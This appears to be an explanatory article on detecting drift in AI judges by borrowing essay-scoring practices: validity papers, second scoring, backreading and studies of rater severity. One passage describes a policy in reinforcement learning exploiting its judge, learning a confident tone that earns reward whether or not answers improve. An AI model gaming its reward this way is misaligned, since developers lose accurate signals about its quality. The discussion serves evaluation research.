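# Monitoring AI judges for drift using practices from standardized essay scoring

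## What is drift in a judge, and why compare AI judges with essay raters?

Drift, in the scoring of written work, is a change over time in the score that a rater would give to the same response under the same rubric. A rater is the person or program that assigns the scores, and a rubric states in writing what earns each score. Testing organizations have studied drift for decades because they employ hundreds or thousands of people to score essays, and a student's result should not depend on whether someone read the essay on the first morning or in the last week. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes raters who move away from shared criteria within one scoring session from standards that differ between sessions. Drift as defined here includes both.

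AI developers now have a similar problem. They use language models to score the outputs of other models, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, and these AI judges can change too. Some researchers have started to borrow methods from essay scoring. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve language models with the checks that measurement specialists use on human essay raters. How well such methods work for AI judges depends on how similar the two kinds of rater are.

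### How a rater scores an essay

In spring 2026, students taking the English I test in Texas read a short play about a contest for basketball shoes and wrote an essay on how its stage directions develop a character. The rubric in the Texas Education Agency's *English I Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026) allows up to three points for organization and development of ideas, and up to two for conventions such as grammar and spelling. Two raters score each essay, and the agency adds their scores, for a maximum of ten. For ideas, a three-point essay has a thesis that is "clear and fully developed", and a two-point essay has one that is "present and partially developed". Raters have to judge what counts as "fully" developed, because they can't determine it by counting.

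Organizations therefore teach the rubric by example. The Texas guide prints real student essays at every score, each with a note explaining the result. One of the essays that earned zero runs to two full paragraphs and follows the characters' feelings through the plot, but it never mentions the stage directions. A kindly reader might well have given it a point. A collection of annotated responses like this is an exemplar set. (Testing organizations usually call it an anchor set, a name that AI researchers use for something else: a fixed set of human-scored outputs that an AI judge rescores at intervals.)

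*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) describes the usual order of rater training in a testing program that covered about 1.7 million American students. Raters study the rubric, then the exemplars, and then practise on further responses with feedback. Before scoring live responses, they must pass a qualifying test that compares their scores with experts' scores.

### How an AI judge scores an output

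An AI judge receives a prompt containing the user's request, the output to score, instructions for formatting the score, and usually a rubric or a reference answer. It then generates the score as text, sometimes with reasons. In one experiment in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the judge is Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model that scores each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers rescale these scores to run from 0 to 1.

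Other designs split the judgement into parts. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the judge decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. A program then adds the weights of the criteria met, some of which are negative, and divides the result by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has two desirable criteria worth 3 and 2 points and a fault worth −1. An answer that meets only the 3-point criterion and has the fault scores 2 out of 5, or 0.4. A judge may also pick the better of two answers without scoring either.

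Developers accept this complexity because many outputs can't be checked mechanically. A program can test whether a sum is right or whether code runs, but not whether a summary or a piece of advice is good. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based scoring, describes rubric scores used in training as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

### What the scores are for

AI judges are most commonly used to compare models, at least in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 articles. In 37 of them the judge only scored or compared outputs, in 3 its scores were used to train a model, and in the other 9 it gave feedback inside a system of several cooperating models. If the same unchanged judge scores every model in a comparison, its overall harshness has little effect on the ranking. Comparing this month's score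 with one from last spring is less reliable, because the judge's harshness may have changed in between.

Companies also use judges to monitor a product over time. In January 2026, Anthropic described how the video-editing company Descript moved from manual grading of its AI agent to AI graders, which use criteria from the product team and are periodically calibrated against people. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the typical setup for a live product, in which a judge scores each interaction, a dashboard shows the running average, and an engineer investigates when the average falls. The cause can be hard to identify because either the product or the judge may have changed.

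The last use of AI judges is to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, the judge gives each one a numerical reward, and a training program adjusts the policy's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. The judge's preferences therefore become part of what the policy learns.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to one prompt and rewards each relative to the others. In the form that *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) gives, the "advantage" of answer *i* is

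$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $S_i$ is the judge's score for that answer, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four answers with scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less so. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of such groups as one measure of a judge's usefulness in training.

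If a judge drifts by becoming 0.1 harsher on all four answers, the advantages given by the formula don't change. But if it becomes 0.1 harsher only on answers containing, say, bulleted lists, the drift changes what the policy learns to write.

Outsiders can't easily tell how widely developers train this way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose technical reports suggest the use of rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, but notes that developers often document the practice only partly.

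### Ten essays, scored twice

In an invented example, two raters, A and B, score the same ten essays from 1 to 5 in week 1 and agree on every score. In week 6 they score the essays again, using the same rubric and without seeing their old scores.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, both raters | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
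| Week 6, rater A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Week 6, rater B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Rater A took a point off four of the ten essays. The essays did not get worse, so either A has become stricter or the difference is due to chance. If each change was equally likely to be up or down, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight, so ten essays give us reason to suspect that A has become stricter, but not much more than that.

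Rater B's average has not changed, but six of the ten scores have, all towards the middle of the scale. If the pattern holds on more essays, B has also drifted, in a way that checking only the average would miss.

### Four things that move an average

Outside such an experiment, nobody sees the same ten essays twice. A supervisor sees, or a dashboard shows, the average score for this week's responses, and four different things can change that average.

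One source of change is the rater. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, describe rater drift as change in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, notes that human raters who drift over hours or days tend to do so gradually.

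Scores can also change because the responses change. Weaker essays may happen to arrive late in the scoring period. The users of an AI product may bring it harder requests in December than in November, or the product may really have got worse, which is what its developers want to detect. The task can change too. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* distinguishes rater drift from item drift, in which the characteristics of a test question change, for instance because schools teach differently or the question has become familiar.

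The rubric can also change, in its wording or in its official interpretation. An organization might keep the text but issue a ruling, halfway through scoring, on essays that copy from the reading passage. The resulting shift in scores is intended, and it differs from drift more in who authorized it than in how raters think. A rater who slips into a stricter reading of "fully developed" has drifted, but raters who all adopt that reading on a supervisor's instruction are in effect using a new rubric.

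An AI judge's rubric is usually in its prompt, so editing the criteria there changes the rubric. If a new model version scores differently under the same prompt, that is drift. Li counts both as a changed judge. Grouping them is reasonable for an alarm, since after either change new scores can't be compared directly with last month's, but the two problems need different repairs.

Finally, scores can vary by chance. A person who scores the same essay twice may give it a 3 and then a 2 without changing their standard. Language models do this too, because the software that runs them normally picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Sunkavalli had every judge score each essay at least three times to measure this variation separately from lasting differences between judges.

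### The main rater effects

Rater effects are patterns of error that a rater contributes to scores. The definitions of severity, central tendency and halo below are close to those in *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017). *Reader Calibration and Its Potential Role in Equating* (Linacre, Marr and Myford, 1996) covers differences in consistency as well as severity.

- Severity is a tendency to score lower than a reference, such as experts' scores or the other raters' scores; the opposite is leniency.
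- Central tendency is a habit of keeping scores near the midpoint of the scale.
- Halo is the spread of one overall impression into every sub-score, as when bad spelling drags down the mark for ideas.
- Inconsistency is uneven use of the criteria, so that similar essays get different scores for no visible reason.

These describe how a rater scores at a given time, and drift is a change in any of them. A rater who is equally harsh in weeks 1 and 6 has a severity problem but no drift. In the table, A drifted in severity and B in central tendency. An AI judge that only picks the better of two answers has no severity in this sense, but it can still drift, for example by coming to prefer longer answers.

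### How far the comparison holds

Essay raters and AI judges are most alike in the scoring task. Both apply written criteria whose words need interpretation. Both usually give ordinal scores, which means that a 3 is better than a 2, but the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the scores treats these steps as equal.

Neither essay raters nor AI judges have a directly observable true score to aim at. According to Eckes, the "true" ratings used for essay raters mostly come from a group of experts who reach a consensus. The human scores that developers use to check an AI judge are also people's judgements. Drift in either field therefore means movement relative to other people's judgement, not to a physical standard such as a reference weight. The statistical models used for essay raters can also be applied to AI judges, at least formally. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge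 Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted a model of this kind, with a severity value for each rater, to human and AI raters of text summaries.

The comparison is weaker on why scores change. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, look for effects of practice, fatigue, and early or late position in the scoring period on human raters. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes how the essays a rater has just read can pull the next score up or down. A model with fixed weights does not tire, and it carries nothing over from one output to the next if each is sent in a separate request. But not every user can count on fixed weights, because a provider may replace the model behind a service, and Sunkavalli measured clear shifts in severity between versions. Monitoring an AI judge should therefore focus more on events, such as an update or an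 edited prompt, than on the passage of time.

AI judges and essay raters also differ in number. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* describes a program with 1,329 raters in 98 teams. When one rater becomes harsher, this affects a small share of students, and other raters' scores help reveal the change. One AI judge may do the work of all 1,329, so when it shifts, every score can shift with it, and there are no other raters' scores to compare.

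Essay scoring already has some experience with automated scorers. *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (Texas Education Agency, 2023) describes a program that gives every English-language response its first score, after which at least a quarter of responses go to human scorers. That program learns from human scores on the same question it will score, whereas an AI judge often has only a prompt and its general training.

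The most serious doubt about the comparison is that a policy in training gets repeated feedback from its judge. Students also write to please raters, and teachers coach them on the rubric, but a student sits the test once and gets no score after each draft. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, the runs that used an AI judge lasted 500 steps at a batch size of 32, so the judge scored thousands of answers and the policy's weights moved towards whatever the judge rewarded. If the judge overrates a confident tone, the policy can learn to sound confident whether or not its answers improve. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer screens, lists keeping judges robust under this sustained pressure as an open challenge.

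None of this is drift by the definition at the start. The judge would still give last month's answers the same scores, so rescoring them would reveal no problem, even as its scores for the policy's new answers became steadily less accurate.

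## How do testing organizations check human raters during scoring?

A testing organization can't afford to have experts rescore every essay, so it checks a sample of each rater's work to decide whether to trust the rest. Pearson's *PARCC Final Technical Report for 2018 Administration* (2019) describes such checks in detail. PARCC, the Partnership for Assessment of Readiness for College and Careers, was a group of American states that shared tests in English and mathematics, which Pearson scored. By 2018 software scored most of the online essays, but human raters scored the others, and their scores were used to train the software.

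*Thousands of Scorers Take On the Common-Core Tests* (Gewertz, 2015) reports that 42,000 people were to score 109 million responses that spring for PARCC and Smarter Balanced, the other large group of states with a shared test. Three-quarters of PARCC's raters worked from home. Pearson expected people scoring high school English to finish 18 or 19 responses an hour, or about three minutes each. Most responses had only one reader.

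### Before the first live essay

Suppose a rater joins in spring 2018 to score seventh-graders' essays about literature. This rater has to learn a standard that educators and administrators from the PARCC states have already set. At rangefinding meetings, they read real student responses, work out how the rubric applies and agree on a score for each response. They do this before raters score the field test, a trial run of new questions, and meet again before live scoring to review the training material. Most later checks are based on these consensus scores, so a rater who repeats a poor decision by the committee can still pass them.

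Pearson then assembles a set of exemplars for each trait, with three annotated responses at each score point. An essay about literature has two traits, one covering reading comprehension and written expression and the other covering conventions. The exemplars are clear cases. The 30 practice responses include harder ones that fall near the boundary between two scores or take an unusual approach. The rater scores the practice responses and compares the results with the approved scores.

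The qualifying test consists of three sets of ten essays without notes. On at least two of the sets, the rater must match the approved scores exactly on at least 70 percent of ratings, counting both traits together. On at least one set, each trait must reach 70 percent separately. Across all three sets, 96 percent of ratings must fall within a point of the approved score. Thirty essays with two traits make 60 ratings, so the rater can miss by more than a point only twice. When Gewertz visited, a group was training to score third-grade mathematics, and 85 percent of those hired passed and went to work.

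Pearson built the qualification sets from clear examples too, so passing shows that a rater understood the rubric but is weaker evidence of how they will score borderline essays. Raters had to qualify on only one question for each task type and grade. For other questions of that type, they studied new exemplars and practice sets but took no further test. The California Department of Education describes a stricter rule for the state's 2024–25 Smarter Balanced tests. Essay raters must pass a qualifying set for every question they score, then score extra validity papers in a practice environment before they see live work.

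### Second scoring

During scoring, Pearson's system randomly picks at least 10 percent of responses for a second score. For English, this score comes from another rater or from the scoring software. Raters can't see whether someone else has already scored an essay. If the two scores are more than a point apart, someone gives a third score, and if that doesn't resolve the difference, a content specialist or scoring director decides.

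Comparing paired raters' scores works well for finding one rater who has moved away from the others. A rater who has become harsh will score below one partner after another, and because the partners change, the difference can be traced to that rater. PARCC expected pairs of English scores to be identical 65 percent of the time and within one point of each other 96 percent of the time. In 2018, the actual rates were 77 and 99.3 percent.

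But second scoring misses drift when all raters drift in the same direction. For example, in the first week they might all give a 3 to essays with a clear thesis and thin evidence, but by the fourth week give such essays a 2. Their agreement rate could stay at 77 percent or even rise, while students whose essays were scored later would lose a point. This is plausible because raters on one team hear the same remarks from the same supervisor.

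California reduces the problem by using only "expert raters" for second reads. These are the raters whose scores on validity papers are currently the most accurate, and the scoring contractor updates the list daily. A disagreement with an expert is better evidence of an error than a disagreement with a randomly chosen colleague, because the expert's own scores have been close to the agreed standard that week.

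Experts also dispute whether to correct scores when two raters disagree. Palermo argues in *The Quest for Consistency* that doing so is unfair when only a sample of responses gets a second score. In Palermo's example, two students write answers of similar quality and each gets a 0 from the first rater. One answer is in the sample, the second rater gives it a 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. The other student keeps the 0. Palermo would either score everything twice or use double scoring only to measure consistency, and would wipe and rescore responses whose two scores clearly show an error. The argument seems right about PARCC's procedure, but it also partly applies to wiping and rescoring, because a student with a badly wrong score still gets a new one only if the answer was in the sample.

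### Validity papers

PARCC's raters received one validity paper for every 25 live responses. Validity papers looked like any other response, but experts had already scored them. Raters of English had to match the expert score exactly on 65 percent of these papers and come within one point on 96 percent. Pearson sometimes also used the papers to teach raters, by immediately showing anyone who mis-scored one the correct score and a short explanation.

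Validity papers can reveal a drift that all raters share, because the expert scores stay fixed. In the example above, raters in the fourth week would give a 2 to validity papers with an expert score of 3. California's contractor checks whether raters as a group score the papers consistently high or low. If they do, scoring leaders have the whole group review training responses of the kind they are getting wrong.

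The usefulness of validity papers depends on who chose them. According to the 2017 specifications for MCAS, the Massachusetts state test whose essays Pearson also scored, supervisors looked for "solid" examples among live responses, and scoring directors approved them. Solid examples are easier to score than borderline ones, so raters are probably more accurate on them than on ordinary essays. And if supervisors choose and score new validity papers halfway through the season, any drift in their own scoring affects the reference scores. California partly guards against this by keeping some validity papers from the field test, whose results set the original scale.

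Validity papers are also slow to show a change in one rater. Say that a rater used to match the expert score on 80 percent of papers and now does so on 65 percent. A supervisor wants a test that wrongly accuses an unchanged rater no more than 5 percent of the time and catches a fall of this size 80 percent of the time. The usual approximation for the number of papers is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20} + 0.842\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35}}{0.80 - 0.65}\right)^2 \approx 50$$

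The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 percent and the 80 percent. Each square root is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result at the old or new accuracy. In practice, the supervisor might act when a rater gets 35 or fewer of 50 papers right. A rater still at 80 percent accuracy will do that badly about 6 percent of the time, and one who has fallen to 65 percent will do so about 81 percent of the time.

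If raters get one validity paper for every 25 live responses, a rater scores 1,250 live responses in the time it takes to see 50 validity papers. At the speed Pearson expected for high school English, that takes about 68 hours, or more than eight full working days, and all those scores would count unless someone went back to them. Validity papers are much better at finding a small drift in the group than in an individual. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80 to 75 percent, takes about 420 papers and more than 10,000 live responses, which is likely more than one person will score in a season. But if 100 raters all slip by that amount together, their pooled results reach 420 papers after each has scored only about 105 live responses.

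PARCC's 65 percent requirement might not have removed the rater in this example either. A fall from 80 to 65 percent is a large drift by the definition used here, but it leaves the rater exactly at the minimum. The rule catches inaccurate raters, whether or not they have changed. Finding raters who have changed requires comparing their results with their own earlier ones.

To check whether scoring standards have changed between years, testing organizations can have raters score responses from an earlier year, which is called trend scoring. In 2017, the MCAS specifications called for mixing 200 responses from an earlier administration into the scoring of certain questions, so that analysts could see whether the new raters were applying the old standard. Validity papers newly chosen each spring can't replace trend scoring, because the standards of the people choosing them may also have shifted.

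### Backreading

In backreading, a supervisor checks whether the scores a rater has already given are right. Pearson's supervisors did this for about 5 percent of PARCC's human-scored responses. Pearson calls backreading a primary tool against drift, specifically the kind in which raters begin to compare essays with one another instead of with the training responses. An average essay can then look excellent after a long run of weak ones.

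Backreading checks raters on the essays they actually score, including the odd and borderline ones that rarely become validity papers. It can also help a supervisor see why a rater is going wrong. For example, a supervisor who reads ten essays side by side might notice that a rater marks down every essay that opens with a question, which a percentage in a report wouldn't reveal. Supervisors can also backread some raters more than others. On the Massachusetts test, Pearson increased backreading for raters whose exact agreement on validity papers had fallen to within 5 percent of the minimum.

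In backreading, PARCC's supervisors saw the rater's score before giving their own, which Pearson said helps them coach raters. But if an essay could reasonably get a 2 or a 3, a supervisor can more easily accept a 2 after seeing that the rater gave one, so backreading probably finds fewer errors than a blind second reading of the same essays would.

Backreading also depends on the supervisor's own standard. A supervisor who has become lenient will approve lenient scores and may correct raters who haven't drifted, which spreads the leniency to the whole team. PARCC had scoring directors backread the supervisors as well as the raters, and content specialists monitored the directors. On the Massachusetts test, Pearson allowed up to 20 raters for each supervisor. Joseph Martineau, a former head of testing in Michigan, told Gewertz that he worried less about the subjectivity of 42,000 raters than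 about whether the industry could find enough good people to lead them.

Pearson contradicts itself about whether the supervisor's score replaced the rater's. In its passage on backreading, it writes that these scores "did not override the original score" and served only to monitor the rater. But its rules for final scores rank a backread score above the rater's, and it repeats in the section on automated scoring that the backread score is the one reported. The Massachusetts specifications, which covered PARCC questions that Pearson scored for the state, also make the backread score final. This suggests that overriding was normal, but it doesn't settle what Pearson did for PARCC in 2018. If the supervisor's score did replace the rater's, backreading corrected some students' results directly, and Palermo's objection about unequal treatment applies to it too.

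### When a rater fails a check

A rater who fell below PARCC's requirements on validity papers went through a series of interventions. The last was a targeted calibration set, a short test on pre-scored responses. If a rater failed this test, Pearson stopped them from scoring the question it covered and deleted every score they had given on that question.

The Massachusetts specifications describe the steps in more detail for that state's own questions:

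1. After at least 10 validity papers, a rater below the minimum gets a warning.
2. If 5 more papers show no improvement, the system locks the rater out and gives them a targeted calibration set of 10 papers.
3. A rater who passes returns to live scoring, and the system checks their results again after every 10 validity papers.
4. If the rater falls below the minimum again, Pearson releases them from the project and resets all their scores.

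Ten papers is a very small sample. If the minimum is 65 percent and each paper has one score, a rater with a true accuracy of 80 percent will get 6 or fewer right about one time in eight and receive an undeserved warning. A rater with a true accuracy of 65 percent will be warned only about half the time. These odds would be hard to defend as grounds for dismissal, but they are reasonable for a warning because a false alarm does the rater little harm and results on the next papers will probably correct it.

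Measured Progress, the company that scored the state's science and high school tests, checked raters every morning instead. Starting on the second day of scoring a question, a rater had to score five pre-scored responses and match at least four of the scores exactly before starting work. A rater with a true accuracy of 80 percent would fail about one morning in four. The penalty was again mild. The rater discussed the five responses with a supervisor, who decided when the rater could begin.

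PARCC's scoring directors also gave raters calibration sets regularly, even when no one had failed a check, to reinforce the rangefinding standards or correct a trend. They used the sets to introduce new scoring decisions too, such as how to treat a kind of answer that the committee hadn't foreseen. Unless someone then rescores the earlier responses, two students who wrote the same thing may get different scores even though every rater followed instructions.

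Deleting all of a rater's scores wastes work, since some of them were surely correct. But nobody has to work out when the rater went wrong, which is very uncertain when one paper in 25 is a validity paper. Other programs delete less. Measured Progress voided the scores from a single day or evening shift, and California resets the scores a rater gave during a period of poor performance. This wastes less work, but some bad scores will survive if the drift began before anyone noticed it.

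### Current programs

These procedures are still in use. The Illinois State Board of Education lists second scoring, backreading and validity responses in its 2023–24 technical report for a test descended from PARCC. Massachusetts and Rhode Island now score their tests in a single pool, and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* covers the work of 388 raters and 24 leaders. The table compares that program and California's with PARCC.

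| | PARCC, 2018 | California, 2024–25 | Massachusetts and Rhode Island, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity papers | 1 for every 25 live responses | 5% of responses scored | 5% of responses scored |
| Second scoring | At least 10%, by raters or software | 10%, by expert raters only | 10% of responses that only humans score |
| Supervisor review | About 5% of human-scored responses | Every rater daily at first, then more selective | Aimed at raters whose results suggest drift |
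| Raters who don't improve | Removal from the question, deletion of all their scores on it | Removal, deletion of scores from the bad period | Removal from the question, deletion of scores from the affected period |

At 5 percent, 50 validity papers arrive over about 950 live responses instead of 1,250, so the detection problem is only slightly smaller. A larger change is that supervisors in the joint program rely on validity papers and second scores to decide whose work to review. When they find many errors of one kind, they can return a few examples to the rater and correct the other scores themselves. This uses their time well if the rater's drift has already shown up in the validity results or second scores.

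Essay scoring in the joint program involves less human cross-checking than it did in PARCC. According to Massachusetts DESE, the state's education department, software gives essays in grades 3 to 8 their first score. In 2025 no two people independently scored the same essay in these grades, so there is no figure for how well human essay raters agreed. For the two short reading questions that only humans scored, raters agreed exactly on 61 and 57 percent of the responses that two people read, below the 65 percent that PARCC expected on essays. The tasks are different, so this doesn't prove that the raters were worse, but a program can run all these checks and still have a lot of disagreement. Similarly, in California about a third of the 1,205 questions that people scored fell short of at least one of the agreement thresholds, which included a stricter one that the testing company had added.

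England runs the same kind of system on a larger scale. For summer 2025, Ofqual, the exams regulator, counted more than 17 million scripts and around 73,000 examiner contracts. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that most exam boards use "seeds" to check on-screen marking. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose student responses to use as seeds and agree a mark for each. The seeds are then mixed at random into the responses that examiners mark. An examiner whose mark for a seed is very different from the agreed mark may have to stop, retrain and pass a check before continuing, and the board may review the marks already given.

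For scripts on paper, examiners send samples of their marking to a more senior examiner. This has the same weaknesses as backreading, and an examiner who knows which scripts the senior examiner will see can also take extra care over them. WJEC, one of the boards, specifies a sample of ten scripts. If the marks are inaccurate, the board can have a senior examiner mark the scripts again, or it can adjust the examiner's marks across all or part of the range. Adjustment preserves marking that PARCC would have discarded, but it works far better for an examiner who is consistently two marks too harsh than for one who is harsh on some days and generous on others.

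## How much do human raters drift, and does monitoring correct it?

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tried to measure how much raters drift and whether monitoring corrects it. They followed raters who were scoring an essay for the Golden State Examination, a testing program for California high school students, and estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods. During scoring, they gave feedback to the table leaders, who each supervised a group of raters. The leaders interpreted it for their raters. A control condition was supposed to show what would happen without the feedback.

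The raters drifted towards average severity, with harsh raters becoming milder and mild raters becoming harsher. But the comparison with the control condition failed, which Hoskens and Wilson blamed on contamination among the table leaders. Presumably the feedback reached raters who weren't meant to get it, so we can't tell from this study whether feedback caused the convergence. Some of the convergence could also be chance, because the raters who look most extreme in one period look that way partly through luck, and will tend to look less extreme in the next.

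A rater can also move closer to the group's average without becoming more accurate. If that average is half a point too lenient, a harsh rater who moves towards it may be moving away from the experts' standard.

### How far individual raters move

Only one reader scored each essay on the Advanced Placement English Literature exam, which American high school students take for college credit, so there were no second scores to compare. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*, used benchmark essays instead. A panel of experienced readers agreed on scores for these essays, and the researchers distributed copies to the other readers during live scoring. They also recorded when each reader started and finished each packet of essays. The design let them look separately for changes in readers' severity,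 accuracy and use of the score categories.

In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analyzed scores from a 2002 exam and found that some readers' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale.

*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) is a better source for the size of the changes. Park followed two groups of raters. One scored essays for a national teacher certification test on a scale of 1 to 6, over seven administrations. The other scored a high school writing test on a scale of 1 to 4, each month for a year. Park estimated where each rater placed the boundaries between neighbouring scores and whether those boundaries moved.

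On the certification test, some of the 32 raters became stricter and others more lenient, with no overall trend. Their average boundaries moved by at most 0.003 per administration on a scale where neighbouring scores are 0.2 apart. Over the whole study, that is less than a tenth of the distance between two scores, and it could easily be due to chance. On the writing test, the average boundaries of 18 raters did move, but by no more than about an eighth of that distance over the year. Five of these raters hardly moved, while three became stricter in some months and more lenient in others.

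These figures probably understate drift. Park included only raters who worked in at least six of the administrations or months, which would leave out anyone the program removed early. The details also depend on the statistical model. In one model, the writing raters became much better at telling strong essays from weak ones during the year, but two others showed no change.

Park then simulated the effect of drift on final scores. When six of ten raters became stricter by a fifth to a quarter of the distance between scores, the share of essays that the model classified correctly fell only from 84 to about 82 percent. The raters' ability to tell essays apart mattered far more. Doubling it, on average, raised the share from 62 to 84 percent. But the model re-estimated each rater's severity after the change, so it could compensate for most of the drift. A program that only adds up raw scores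 can't make this correction.

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* is the largest study of the group. It uses 644,670 scores that raters gave to validity papers in spring 2017, or about 485 per rater. The papers were short answers worth up to two points, since the author excluded full essays. Scores differed from the experts' scores by an average of 0.15 points, equivalent to a one-point error on about one paper in seven. This average hardly changed over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day.

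Lasting differences between raters accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in the size of errors, while differences between responses accounted for 22 percent, because some responses are harder to score than others. A supervisor who sees a rater's accuracy fall should therefore check which validity papers the rater was given that week.

The same article summarizes similar findings from *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011). New raters, experienced raters and team leaders scored an English essay about equally accurately and changed in similar ways over time, but scoring varied significantly within individual raters.

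### When the whole group moves

Individual drift partly averages out. If 100 raters each shift at random, some up and some down, typically by 0.2 points, the average score shifts by only about $0.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$ points. If all 100 become 0.2 points harsher, the average falls by 0.2, and hiring more raters won't help. Averaging also reduces the error from drift more in a state's results than in a student's score, because only one or two people read each student's essay.

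The stable accuracy in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* doesn't rule out group drift, because the paper measured only the size of errors, not their direction. If raters scored 15 percent of papers one point too high in the first week and 15 percent one point too low in the last, the average size of the error would be 0.15 points in both weeks, even though the average score would have fallen by 0.3 points.

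Two studies that tracked the direction of drift found small shifts in whole groups. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report for England's National Assessment Agency, compares markers' scores on a school writing test with marks from an expert panel. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new markers were on average 0.9 of a mark too harsh at the first check, and experienced markers were 0.4 too harsh. By the fifth check, the new markers had become half a mark more lenient and the experienced markers a quarter of a mark more lenient. Both groups had moved closer to the panel's marks, so an alarm that treated every change as a loss of accuracy would have been wrong here. Most of the other changes in the report were not statistically significant.

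The markers knew these scripts were checks and that they could lose their jobs if they did poorly, so they may have marked other scripts less carefully. Some of the improvement may also have come from removing the harshest markers between checks.

The other study covers a longer period. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes work by three of the scoring company's researchers on a test that several American states shared from 2016 to 2018. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, it became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait being scored. The combined effect on students' final results was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

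That is more reassuring about the students' results than about the raters. Opposite shifts on two traits can cancel in a total, and the total presumably also includes questions that people didn't score. Drift would be more visible in essay scores reported alone or by trait. Testing organizations still work on detecting it. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, study how to measure consistency when raters score the same question on more than one occasion.

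Raters on the same team can also share errors. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, studied 567 raters who marked A-levels, the exams English students take at about 18. The raters worked in 110 teams, each trained face to face by its supervisor. Differences between teams accounted for 16 percent of the variation in the size of errors, and differences between raters on the same team for only 6 percent. Baird and colleagues conclude that supervisors created their own scoring cultures during training, even though everyone had the principal examiner's marks for the practice scripts.

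In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, teams accounted for less than 1 percent. That program trained its remote raters with scripted videos, which may have kept teams from developing separate cultures, but its short answers also left less room for interpretation than many A-level questions. The A-level data come from the start of marking, so they show shared error rather than drift. Still, a supervisor who can give a team its own standard in one day can presumably change that standard later.

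### Why raters drift

The evidence here for fatigue, the most obvious explanation, is weak. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, evening raters made about one more one-point error in every 80 papers than day raters. But evening shifts lasted 3.75 hours and day shifts 6.5, so if long hours were the main problem, day raters should have done worse. Evening raters may have come in tired from another job, or different kinds of people may choose to work evenings. The author tracked accuracy by day, not by hour, and could have missed a decline within a shift. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues timed each packet of essays, which allows a closer test.

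The idea that raters compare essays with one another has better support. Park describes an experiment by Hughes and Keeling (1984) in which 156 first-year college students scored essays by high school students. An essay tended to get a higher score if it came after a poor one, and giving the raters model essays to refer to did not reduce the effect. These were not professional raters, but the result is a problem for testing organizations, which rely mainly on model essays to prevent such comparisons.

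When raters compare essays with one another and the essays arrive in random order, the comparisons push some scores up and others down. The average hardly changes, so this is not yet drift. The comparisons can cause drift when the mix of essays changes over the season. If weaker essays arrive late, for example, raters may lower their standard without noticing.

The effect of gaps between sessions is harder to assess, because studies usually record how much time passed but not whether raters kept scoring during it. Park cites a three-month study of a clinical skills test by McKinley and Boulet (2004), which found that some raters drifted significantly even in a sample chosen for its stability. Park also reports that Harik and colleagues (2009) used estimates of each rater's severity to correct scores on a clinical skills exam. The corrections worked within one or two months, but after five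 or six months they were useless or even harmful because the raters' severity had changed. Neither study shows whether raters change because they take a break from scoring or because they continue.

### Does correction restore accuracy?

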